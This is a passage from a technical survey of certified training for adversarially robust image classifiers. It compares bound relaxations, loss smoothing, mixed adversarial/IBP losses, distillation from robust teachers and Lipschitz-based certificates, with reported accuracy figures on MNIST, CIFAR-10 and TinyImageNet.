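The theorem does not cover CROWN, which is tighter than IBP on most networks but not on all. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP and found that IBP certified 89.3% of test images at radius 0.3, while CROWN certified only 34.7%. Jovanović and colleagues ran the reverse test and found that IBP certified none of the images for their CROWN-trained convolutional network. Training adapts a network to the bound used in the loss, so a bound's tightness on an ordinary network does not reliably predict its tightness on one trained for certification.

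Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear relaxations over-regularise networks at large radii. In a small MNIST network trained with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method, the weights of one layer stopped growing and began to shrink once the radius reached about 0.2. The share of uncertified images began to rise at about the same point. This is a symptom, though, and doesn't explain why gradient descent misses better weights.

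### Jumps and curvature in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues proposed two further properties that matter for training. Continuity means that the output bounds change gradually as the weights change, without jumps. A one-neuron network from Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, shows how a jump arises:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1

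The only trainable weight is w, and the ReLU's input ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. For w between −1 and 0, the negative part of this range is at least as long as the positive part, so DeepPoly uses the lower line 0, which gives y ≥ 1. Once w exceeds 0, it uses the lower line x + w, which gives y ≥ x + w + 1, whose smallest value is w. The bound drops from 1 to 0 as w passes 0, then climbs back to 1 at w = 1. The true minimum is 1 throughout, and IBP computes it exactly, with no jump, as ReLU(w − 1) + 1 = 1.

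Suppose we minimise this lower bound as a loss, starting from w = 0.5. Gradient descent lowers w until a step takes it below 0. The loss there is 1 and its slope is 0, so further steps can't move w back.

hBox has jumps for a different reason: when a ReLU becomes always on, the bound switches abruptly from constants to the exact line. IBP and DeepZ have none, as Jovanović and colleagues proved. In DeepZ, the parallelogram shrinks smoothly onto the exact line as l or u approaches 0.

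Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound can be as a function of the weights. Shift all first-layer weights by an amount δ along the gradient, and each output bound becomes a ratio of two polynomials in δ, at least piecewise. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can reach. For IBP and hBox it is 1, so the bounds are piecewise linear. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), which divides one weight-dependent number by another, and every further layer compounds the effect. With M neurons per layer, the degree can reach

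2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹

where B is the number of hidden layers minus one. Four hidden layers of 400 neurons give a ceiling above 10¹². High-degree functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck. But this is a worst-case ceiling, and it does not show how rugged the loss is in practice.

By these criteria, IBP is the only one of the five relaxations that is both continuous and insensitive. This fits the ranking, but with only five relaxations, so would many other explanations. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more direct test by varying the number of jumps. They first loosened IBP by widening the interval at every ReLU by 1 on each side, which lowered certified accuracy on MNIST to 80.0%. They then made variants that widened the interval by less, so the bounds were strictly tighter, but by an amount that jumped as the weights changed. With few jumps, the tighter bounds still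 raised certified accuracy to 81.8%, but with very many jumps it fell to 57.0%.

The same group tried to repair the existing relaxations by generating many variants of hBox, DeepZ and CROWN that removed jumps or lowered sensitivity. These changes often loosened the bounds or introduced new jumps, and none of the variants beat IBP. Lee, Lee and colleagues studied the same puzzle in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* and pointed to smoothness, meaning how much the loss varies along the training path.

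### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues left the relaxations alone and smoothed the loss. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at weights θ with its average over random weights nearby:

smoothed loss(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

This noise perturbs the weights during training, whereas randomized smoothing perturbs the input. Balauca and colleagues proved that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable if L does not grow too fast, and argued that smoothing makes local minima shallower. In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.1, the cliff at w = 0 becomes a slope, and a minimum forms near w = 0.17. Gradient descent from w = 0.5 would settle there instead of going over the cliff.

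On a small convolutional network, noise with σ = 10⁻⁶ left the DeepPoly loss rugged, σ = 5 · 10⁻⁵ removed an unwanted local minimum, and σ = 5 · 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues approximated it in two ways. Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE) draws random weight changes, evaluates the loss after adding and after subtracting each one, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. It uses no gradients, so it works even with non-differentiable bounds. But 256 evaluations per step test only 128 directions, a small fraction of the dimensions in even a tiny network. Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) instead averages ordinary gradients at randomly shifted weights. Two samples were enough, which only doubles the computation for training.

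The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.1, measured with a complete verifier for every network.

| Relaxation | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, the tightest relaxation performed best. It also beat IBP trained in the ordinary way, but by less than a percentage point and on a network with only 5,200 parameters.

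The evidence that removing jumps explains the improvement is also weaker than it looks. PGPE started from adversarially trained networks, while the ordinary runs did not. In a separate test of sample sizes on MNIST, the starting network already had 94.02% certified accuracy, and PGPE with 256 evaluations raised it only to 94.19%. RGS used the same training set-up as the ordinary runs, so its comparison is cleaner, but it does not actually smooth over jumps. In the one-neuron example, every sampled slope is 0 or 1, so their average keeps pushing w down past the jump. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of RGS and note that the paradox may have other, undiscovered causes.

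At larger radii, tighter bounds still tend to train worse networks. On MNIST at 0.3, PGPE raised DeepPoly from 66.7% to 74.3%, still below the 77.2% of ordinary IBP training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DeepPoly with PGPE reached 22.2%, compared with 25.7% for ordinary IBP. A five-layer network trained with DeepPoly and RGS at 8/255 certified 25.3%, compared with 29.1% for IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised the DeepPoly result to 29.3%, only slightly above IBP. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii leave so many neurons unstable that certification requires the strong regularisation IBP imposes.

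At small radii the tight bounds did well on larger networks too. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network with 281,000 parameters gave these results:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.9% | 45.4% |
| DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | 65.4% | 53.2% |
| MTL-IBP, a leading method that mixes IBP with adversarial training | 67.0% | 53.8% |
| DeepPoly with RGS | 67.9% | 54.9% |

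DeepPoly without smoothing beat plain IBP here by almost eight points, and adding RGS gained less than two more. A wider network with 1.25 million parameters reached 59.3% with DeepPoly and RGS, compared with 56.4% for MTL-IBP.

The best methods use larger networks, and training those with DeepPoly takes too much compute. MTL-IBP reaches 63.2% certified accuracy at 2/255 with a seven-layer network of 17 million parameters. Even for the small five-layer network, DeepPoly with RGS needed about 350 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10, while IBP took one hour and MTL-IBP just over three. PGPE was even slower, and some runs on networks of 5,200 to 6,800 parameters took more than a week on eight GPUs. So far, for a fixed amount of compute, training a larger network with loose bounds works better than training a smaller one with tight bounds.

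According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), IBP is still used in training because it is easy to optimise, while complete verifiers use tighter bounds. In the 2026 comparison by Kaulen and colleagues, the hybrid method CROWN-IBP still offers some of the best available trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, though not on TinyImageNet.

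## Training for exact verifiers and mixing in adversarial examples

A training loss must be a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss only if it also serves as the proof of robustness. If a complete verifier checks the trained network instead, the loss can underestimate the worst case, as long as training produces a network that is robust and that the verifier can check in reasonable time. Early methods added penalties to adversarial training to make verification faster. Later methods combine adversarial examples with interval bounds and account for most of the best published results for ReLU networks.

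### Making a network quick to verify

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, started from a small MNIST network they had trained adversarially at radius 0.1. Their complete verifier describes a network by linear constraints and considers both the on and the off case for each unstable ReLU. Even with an hour per image, it could prove robustness for only 19% of the images they tried. Each row of the table adds one change in training to the row above.

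| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| + removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |

The first row covers 100 test images. The others cover all 10,000, with a limit of two minutes each.

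An ℓ1 penalty adds the absolute values of all the weights to the loss, which drives many weights towards zero. Every weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude is then set to exactly zero. This sparsity leaves fewer variables in the verifier's constraints. The last step removes ReLUs that are almost always on or almost always off. If fewer than 10% of the training images switch a neuron on, the constant 0 replaces it, and if fewer than 10% switch it off, the neuron is changed to pass its input through unchanged.

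Adversarial training already favours small weights to some extent. An ℓ∞ change of size ε can raise a linear function w·x + b by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so keeping that sum small helps resist attacks. The first row of the table shows that this effect is not enough on its own.

The number of unstable neurons remained the main bottleneck, so Xiao and colleagues penalised instability directly. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, they added

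−tanh(1 + u·l)

to the loss. The product u·l is positive if both bounds have the same sign, which makes the neuron stable, and negative if they have opposite signs. A neuron with bounds 0.2 and 0.9 contributes −0.83, while one with bounds −2 and 3 contributes almost 1. Multiplying the signs of the two bounds would identify unstable neurons exactly, but the result is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which can overestimate the number of unstable neurons but never misses one.

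On MNIST at radius 0.1, a strong version of this penalty cut the number of unstable neurons by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. Milder versions that lowered it by less than half a point still made verification 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, verification was 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. The next table compares networks with and without the penalty. Both kinds include the earlier steps, and the verifier again had two minutes per image.

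| Task and radius | Stability penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | no | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | yes | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | no | 97.75% | 91.64% | 77.99% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | yes | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | no | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | yes | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% |
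| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | no | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

In the last pair of rows, certified accuracy nearly triples while accuracy under attack falls by more than four points. Certified accuracy rose because the penalty let the verifier finish within its time limit much more often, not because it made the network harder to fool. The true robust accuracy lies between 7% and 31% without the penalty and between 20% and 27% with it, so it may even have fallen.

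The approach did not scale well. A larger MNIST network resisted PGD on 93.3% of images at radius 0.3, more than the small one, but the verifier could certify only 59.6% of the first 1,000. IBP training, which appeared the same year, reached 92.0% on that task.

IBP-R, a 2022 method, also stabilises neurons. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes it as training on attacks from a region larger than the one to be certified and penalising the area of the relaxations that the verifier will use later. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, the penalty is proportional to u·|l|, which is twice the area of the triangle around the ReLU. This product keeps growing as a neuron becomes more unstable, whereas the tanh penalty levels off and stops giving a useful gradient. IBP-R certified 62.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255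 with 78.2% clean accuracy, though some of the improvement over Xiao and colleagues must come from a larger network and a newer verifier. At 8/255 it certified only 27.9%, compared with 35.0% for plain IBP.

### Attacking a relaxation from inside the network

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev published in 2020, looks for adversarial examples in the hidden layers. The first stage is ordinary adversarial training. The next stage freezes the first layer and computes a DeepZ relaxation of everything that layer could output. PGD then searches this region for the point with the highest loss, and the remaining layers train on it. Each later stage freezes one more layer and moves the attack one layer deeper.

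The relaxed region contains points that no allowed image can produce. An attack inside it can therefore be stronger than any attack on the image, and training on such attacks teaches the later layers to tolerate the looseness that arises during verification. COLT certified 60.5% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 with 78.4% clean accuracy, far more than the IBP networks of the time. At 8/255 it certified only 27.5%, and De Palma and colleagues describe this kind of layer-by-layer training as computationally demanding.

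### Interval bounds on a small box

SABR, short for "small adversarial bounding regions", is much simpler. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, kept IBP but applied it to a small part of the allowed set, in four steps:

1. Run PGD to find an allowed image x* with a high loss.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, where λ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1.
3. Move x* just far enough inwards that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the allowed set.
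4. Pass this small box through the network with IBP and train on the resulting loss.

With a radius ε of 0.1 and λ = 0.1, if the attack raises a pixel from 0.5 to 0.6, step 3 moves it back to 0.59, and IBP receives the interval from 0.58 to 0.60 instead of the full interval from 0.4 to 0.6. With λ = 1 the method is plain IBP, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. For any λ below 1, the loss is not a guaranteed upper bound, because the worst input may lie outside the small box.

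Shrinking the box reduces the slack more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers widen a box by a factor of 10 to 100. ReLUs narrow it, and they narrow small boxes proportionally more. For example, if a ReLU's input is centred on −1 with a half-width of 0.5, the neuron is always off and its output has width 0. If the half-width is 2, the input reaches 1 and the output can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Müller and colleagues proved that the average output width grows faster than the input width whenever inputs are negative more often than positive, which is typical of trained networks.

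The small box also changes the balance between two terms in the loss. For each wrong class, the IBP loss depends on the centre of an interval of score differences plus its half-width. The centre roughly measures how well the network classifies the attacked image. The half-width penalises sensitivity to further changes, together with all the slack in the bounds, and a smaller box reduces its influence. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues compared the gradient of each training loss with the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean images. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05.

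The resulting networks are still easy to verify. Using interval bounds over the full allowed set, 1.2% of neurons were unstable in an IBP-trained network, 3.7% in a SABR-trained one and 65.5% in an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also weakens the interval bounds by multiplying them by a constant below 1 before each activation, which Kaulen and colleagues call ReLU shrinking.

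### Splitting the network between bounds and attacks

TAPS divides the network into two parts, rather than dividing the input as SABR does. IBP propagates the full input box through the first part, giving an interval for each neuron at the split. PGD then searches the box formed by these intervals for the point that produces the highest loss in the second part. IBP overestimates the range of the first part's outputs, while PGD underestimates the worst-case loss in the second, and Mao and colleagues explain that these errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class because certification has to rule out all of them.

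COLT froze the layers below its attack, but TAPS trains both parts of the network together, so it has to pass gradients from the point that PGD found back to the first part's interval bounds. *TAPS* (2023) calls the rule for this a gradient connector. In each coordinate, a bound gets the full gradient when the point lies on it, and this share falls steadily to zero at the middle of the interval. The rule is a compromise between two simpler ones. The first passes the gradient to a bound only when the point lies exactly on it, because the bounds influence the point only by stopping it from going further. Under that rule, a tiny movement away from the bound switches the gradient off, which makes training erratic. The second shares the gradient linearly between both bounds, which avoids this problem but still sends some gradient to the lower bound when the point is right next to the upper one.

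STAPS combines the two methods by starting TAPS from SABR's small box. In the original reports for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS certified 61.6% of images, SABR 62.8% and STAPS 63.0%. Adding the hidden-layer attack to SABR therefore gained only 0.2 points there, but 1.7 points on TinyImageNet.

### Mixing the two losses directly

De Palma and colleagues suspected that the details of these constructions mattered less than one property they called expressivity. A family of losses is expressive if a single number α can move it continuously from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the IBP loss at α = 1, rising all the way and never leaving the range between them. SABR qualifies, with λ in the role of α. To test the idea, they built three deliberately simple losses:

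- CC-IBP mixes the leads of the correct class. It takes (1 − α) times the lead at the attacked image plus α times the IBP lower bound on the lead, and computes the usual loss from the result.
- MTL-IBP mixes the losses themselves: (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · IBP loss.
- Exp-IBP multiplies them: (adversarial loss)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α.

"CC" stands for convex combination, "MTL" for multi-task learning and "Exp" for the exponents.

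The same α can affect the three losses very differently. Suppose there are two classes, the adversarial loss on an image is 0.5, and the IBP bound is so loose that its loss is 50. With α = 0.01, CC-IBP gives 0.73, MTL-IBP gives 1.00 and Exp-IBP gives 0.52. In MTL-IBP, the IBP loss is so large that it contributes half of the total despite its 1% weight. The bound barely affects Exp-IBP at this α, so Exp-IBP needs a larger α for a similar effect.

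De Palma and colleagues' best values of α on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. At 2/255, CC-IBP worked best near 0.01, MTL-IBP between 0.001 and 0.01, and Exp-IBP in a narrow range around 0.1. At 8/255, all three worked best near 0.5.

The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent, as first reported for each method. The IBP row gives results for the 2021 version by Shi and colleagues.

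| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 25.9 / 17.9 |
| COLT | 78.4 / 60.5 | 51.7 / 27.5 | – |
| IBP-R | 78.2 / 62.0 | 51.4 / 27.9 | – |
| SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 28.9 / 20.5 |
| TAPS | 75.1 / 61.6 | 49.8 / 35.1 | 28.3 / 20.8 |
| STAPS | 79.8 / 63.0 | 52.8 / 34.7 | 29.0 / 22.2 |
| CC-IBP | 80.1 / 63.8 | 53.7 / 35.3 | 38.6 / 26.4 |
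| MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 37.6 / 26.1 |
| Exp-IBP | 80.6 / 61.7 | 54.0 / 35.0 | 38.7 / 26.2 |

At 2/255, mixing in adversarial examples adds about ten points of certified accuracy and more than twelve of clean accuracy. At 8/255, it adds up to five points of clean accuracy and almost no certified accuracy.

The simple losses matched or beat the more elaborate ones, most clearly on TinyImageNet. But much of that lead came from tuning. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR on TinyImageNet with the same care, it performed about as well as the other three.

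The rest of the training procedure also affects certified accuracy. In 2021, Fan and Li combined the adversarial and IBP losses using a specially designed optimiser and a layer-by-layer scheme similar to COLT's. As a baseline, they also tried the plain average of the two losses, which is the MTL-IBP loss with α = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval bounds certified 26.2% of images for this baseline and 34.6% for MTL-IBP with the same α. De Palma and colleagues attribute the gap to Fan and Li's layer-by-layer scheme and to their own use of the initialisation and penalties of Shi and colleagues.

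### Why a small α can raise both accuracies

A verifier can only certify an image that the network classifies correctly, so certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. At 2/255, the IBP network in the table classifies 66.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and CC-IBP certifies nearly as many, 63.8%. Reducing the weight of the bound frees capacity that the network can use to classify more images correctly, and some of those images are provably robust.

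This only works with a strong verifier. Müller and colleagues trained a series of SABR networks with λ between 1 and 0.0125 and checked each one with interval bounds, DeepPoly and a complete verifier. At λ = 1, the three verifiers gave nearly the same result. As λ fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy dropped quickly with interval bounds and more slowly with DeepPoly. With the complete verifier, it rose at first and then fell. Müller and colleagues suggest that the more accurate networks rely on interactions between neurons that only the complete verifier captures.

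If α is too small, training is effectively adversarial training. The network's accuracy under attack is high, but so many neurons are unstable that the verifier runs out of time. Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 in a related method of their own on TinyImageNet. Certified accuracy first improved along with clean accuracy, then collapsed while clean accuracy kept rising. The best α therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the radius. Branch and bound is less effective at large radii, which is one reason training at 8/255 needs much more of the IBP loss.

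De Palma and colleagues found that the α that brings the training loss closest to the worst-case loss is generally not the best choice, although SABR and TAPS were both justified as ways to approximate that loss more closely. They tested CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR on CIFAR-10 images held out from training, and compared networks by their combined clean and worst-case loss. In place of the exact worst-case loss, they used the upper bound that branch and bound reached after 15 seconds on each wrong class. It was better to overestimate the worst case at 2/255 and to underestimate it at 8/255. The result at 2/255 is firmer, because a loss above the branch-and-bound value must also be above the true worst case. A mixed loss seems to work mainly because it pushes the network toward robustness by a suitable amount, rather than because it estimates the worst case accurately.

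Expressivity does not seem to be essential everywhere. In later runs with shared code, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports 26.0% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet for IBP-R, which is not expressive, and 26.4% to 26.5% for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, with clean accuracy of about 41% for all four. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP-R reached 60.8% and the other three reached 63.2% to 63.5%. At 8/255, IBP-R and COLT fall far behind. Being able to reach the IBP loss evidently matters most when the best α is large.

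These methods make certification slower. Interval bounds are usually enough to certify an IBP-trained network, but a network trained with a mixed loss needs the complete verifier to realise its advantage. The later runs allowed the verifier up to ten minutes per image. Certifying a new input in deployment also requires running the verifier on it.

### Distillation from an adversarially trained teacher

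Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiably trained ones, both on clean images and under attack, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy through knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. In both, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student, and only the student needs to be verifiable.

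CC-DIST, the method of *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares features, meaning the outputs of the last hidden layer. The teacher sees the clean image and produces one value per feature. For the student, the method computes each feature at an attacked image and an IBP interval for the same feature over the whole allowed set. It then shrinks the interval towards the attacked value:

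lower end = (1 − α) · attacked value + α · IBP lower bound
upper end = (1 − α) · attacked value + α · IBP upper bound

The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of the interval. Suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's value under attack is 0.8, and the IBP bounds are 0 and 2.4. With α = 0.5, the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6 and the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36. With α = 0.01, it runs from 0.792 to 0.816 and the penalty is about 0.04. Training multiplies these penalties by a fixed weight and adds them to the CC-IBP loss, which uses the same α. Because the last layer is linear, the mixed leads in CC-IBP follow from these feature intervals, so both parts of the loss act on the same quantities.

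Over six runs, distillation raised average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 79.8% to 81.6% and average certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.9% and certified accuracy from 26.5% to 27.6%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point, and certified accuracy stayed the same within the margin of error. Similar penalties also helped SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R at the small radii, mostly in clean accuracy. Students performed worse when their teachers were trained without adversarial training.

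AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, compares only the final outputs. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · IBP loss

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. Only the adversarial part differs from MTL-IBP, and the extra computation is one forward pass through the teacher.

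Melis and colleagues showed that this amounts to adversarial training with soft labels. Ordinary training labels an image 100% "cat", whereas the target here might be 80% "cat" and 20% "dog", if those are the teacher's probabilities. The gradient for each class score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling however far the correct class's score pulls ahead. With this soft label, the loss is lowest when the "cat" score leads the "dog" score by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Melis and colleagues argue that a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP. AD-CERT is not strictly an expressive loss, because its adversarial part is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

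The student's robustness depends on training with attacked images. Without the IBP term, a student that matched its teacher only on clean CIFAR-10 images kept 30.7% accuracy at 2/255 under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. The teacher had 72.4%, and a student that matched it on attacked images reached 73.6%.

The table compares the two methods, again listing clean accuracy before certified accuracy. In the controlled comparison, Melis and colleagues trained networks with both methods themselves, using the same teacher, settings and verifier.

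| Task and radius | AD-CERT, published | CC-DIST, published | AD-CERT, controlled | CC-DIST, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.21 / 65.20 | 81.04 / 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 53.49 / 35.60 | 54.32 / 34.55 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 41.38 / 27.68 | 43.79 / 23.57 |

In the published results, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than CC-DIST's, but its clean accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. The lead in certified accuracy is also small compared with the variation between runs. For CC-DIST at 8/255, the 95% confidence interval was plus or minus half a point.

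AD-CERT's lead is much larger in the controlled comparison, at 5.4 points at 2/255 and 4.1 on TinyImageNet. But CC-DIST did far better in its original experiments, which used the same α and ℓ1 penalty. Melis and colleagues say the main remaining difference is the teacher. The original experiments used the teacher that produced the best student out of several tried. Melis and colleagues saw a similar gap when they varied the teacher, but acknowledge that more tuning could narrow it.

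CC-DIST seems more likely to certify less because its training puts too little pressure on the network to be verifiable, as happens when α is too small. They suggest that it may instead regularise the network more heavily, but heavier regularisation normally lowers clean accuracy, and in their results CC-DIST had the higher clean accuracy on all three tasks. At 2/255 it also kept 70.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, ten points more than the verifier could certify, compared with a gap of three points for AD-CERT.

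Neither form of distillation changes the results much at 8/255, where AD-CERT's certified accuracy is less than one point above that of the 2021 IBP networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* raises the possibility that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this radius, since SortNet, an architecture with a built-in Lipschitz bound, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy.

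## Certificates from a Lipschitz bound

If we know a Lipschitz constant for the network, we can certify a new image with one forward pass and a division, whereas branch and bound can take minutes. The constant holds for every input, so we only have to compute it once, after training.

### From margin to radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of F in the ℓ2 norm:

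‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

The top class loses its lead over another class fastest when its own score falls by some amount a and the other score rises by the same amount. The lead then shrinks by 2a, while the score vector moves a distance of √(a² + a²) = √2·a. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 for each unit that the scores move. A change δ moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖, so the prediction cannot change as long as

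‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) derived this radius and built a training method on it. For example, a margin of 0.4 with L = 1 gives a radius of 0.4/1.414 = 0.283, which is just enough to certify the image at 72/255 (0.282). Certifying it at 108/255 (0.424) would take a margin of 0.6. In the ℓ∞ version, L limits how far any single score can move per unit of the largest pixel change. Both scores can move by the full amount in opposite directions, so the radius is margin/(2L).

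A large margin doesn't show that a network is robust without a bound on L, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary 56-layer network. The margin was 10.2 at the image itself and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

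Bounding each pair of classes separately can tighten the certificate. If L′ is a Lipschitz constant of the layers before the final linear one, the lead of class y over class j shrinks by at most L′‖w_y − w_j‖ per unit of input change, where w_y and w_j are the final layer's weight rows for the two classes. The more similar these rows are, the larger the certified radius for a given lead.

Randomized smoothing also yields a certificate from a Lipschitz bound. If p is the probability that the noisy classifier returns a given class, then Φ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ as a function of the input, whatever the base classifier. The difference between two such scores has Lipschitz constant at most 2/σ, and dividing the top class's lead over the runner-up by 2/σ gives the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved.

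### Multiplying the layers' constants

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) note in *LiST*. The usual substitute is the product bound, which multiplies the constants of the layers. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give a short proof of this bound in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Each layer magnifies a change in its input by at most that layer's constant, so the whole network magnifies a change by at most the product of the constants.

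The ℓ2 constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. A residual connection, which adds a layer's output to its input, has a constant of at most 1 plus that of the layer. Standard transformer attention layers have no finite constant over all inputs, because the weights they apply to the input also depend on it.

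The product bound is loose when consecutive layers stretch different directions the most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4. But together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the bound is 4¹⁰, about a million, and the true constant is still 1.

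Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated this slack for a small MNIST network by comparing the product bound with the steepest slope they could find. After ordinary training, the bound was 39.9 times that slope, though the true ratio could be lower because the search may have missed steeper slopes. The steepest slope found anywhere was only 1.13 times the steepest near a typical image, so most of the slack came from multiplying the layers' bounds rather than from using one constant for all inputs.

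The slack in the product bound disappears if every layer preserves length. An orthogonal matrix does this because it only rotates or reflects its input. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so for a stack of such layers the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant are both 1. This is the main reason many certifiable networks use orthogonal layers.

Power iteration is the standard way to compute a spectral norm. It starts from a random vector u, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns u further towards the direction that W stretches most, so ‖Wu‖ approaches the spectral norm. Weights change little from one training step to the next, so Tsuzuku and colleagues kept u between steps and ran only one round per step. This takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

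### Why ReLU networks waste slope

A certificate is tighter when the network's slope is closer to the maximum that the Lipschitz constant allows. Suppose a single score is positive for one class and negative for the other. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its absolute value at x is at most the distance from x to the decision boundary. The two are equal only if the absolute value falls with slope 1 all the way to the boundary. If it falls with slope 0.5, the certificate covers half the true distance.

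Limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant to 1 makes it hard for the network to reach the maximum slope the bound allows. During backpropagation, each layer can shrink the gradient of the score with respect to the input but never enlarge it. This shrinkage is called gradient attenuation, and ReLU contributes to it by zeroing the gradient through every inactive neuron.

The simplest case is the absolute value |x|, which an unconstrained network computes as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer has weights 1 and −1 and the second has weights 1 and 1, so both have a spectral norm of √2. Dividing each layer's weights by √2 reduces both norms to 1, which meets the constraint, but the network then computes |x|/2, which has half the slope.

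Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that no choice of weights can avoid the problem entirely. Their theorem covers networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations act on one neuron at a time, never decrease and have slope at most 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. For ReLU, this is because the gradient keeps its length only if every neuron that matters is on, which makes the network linear.

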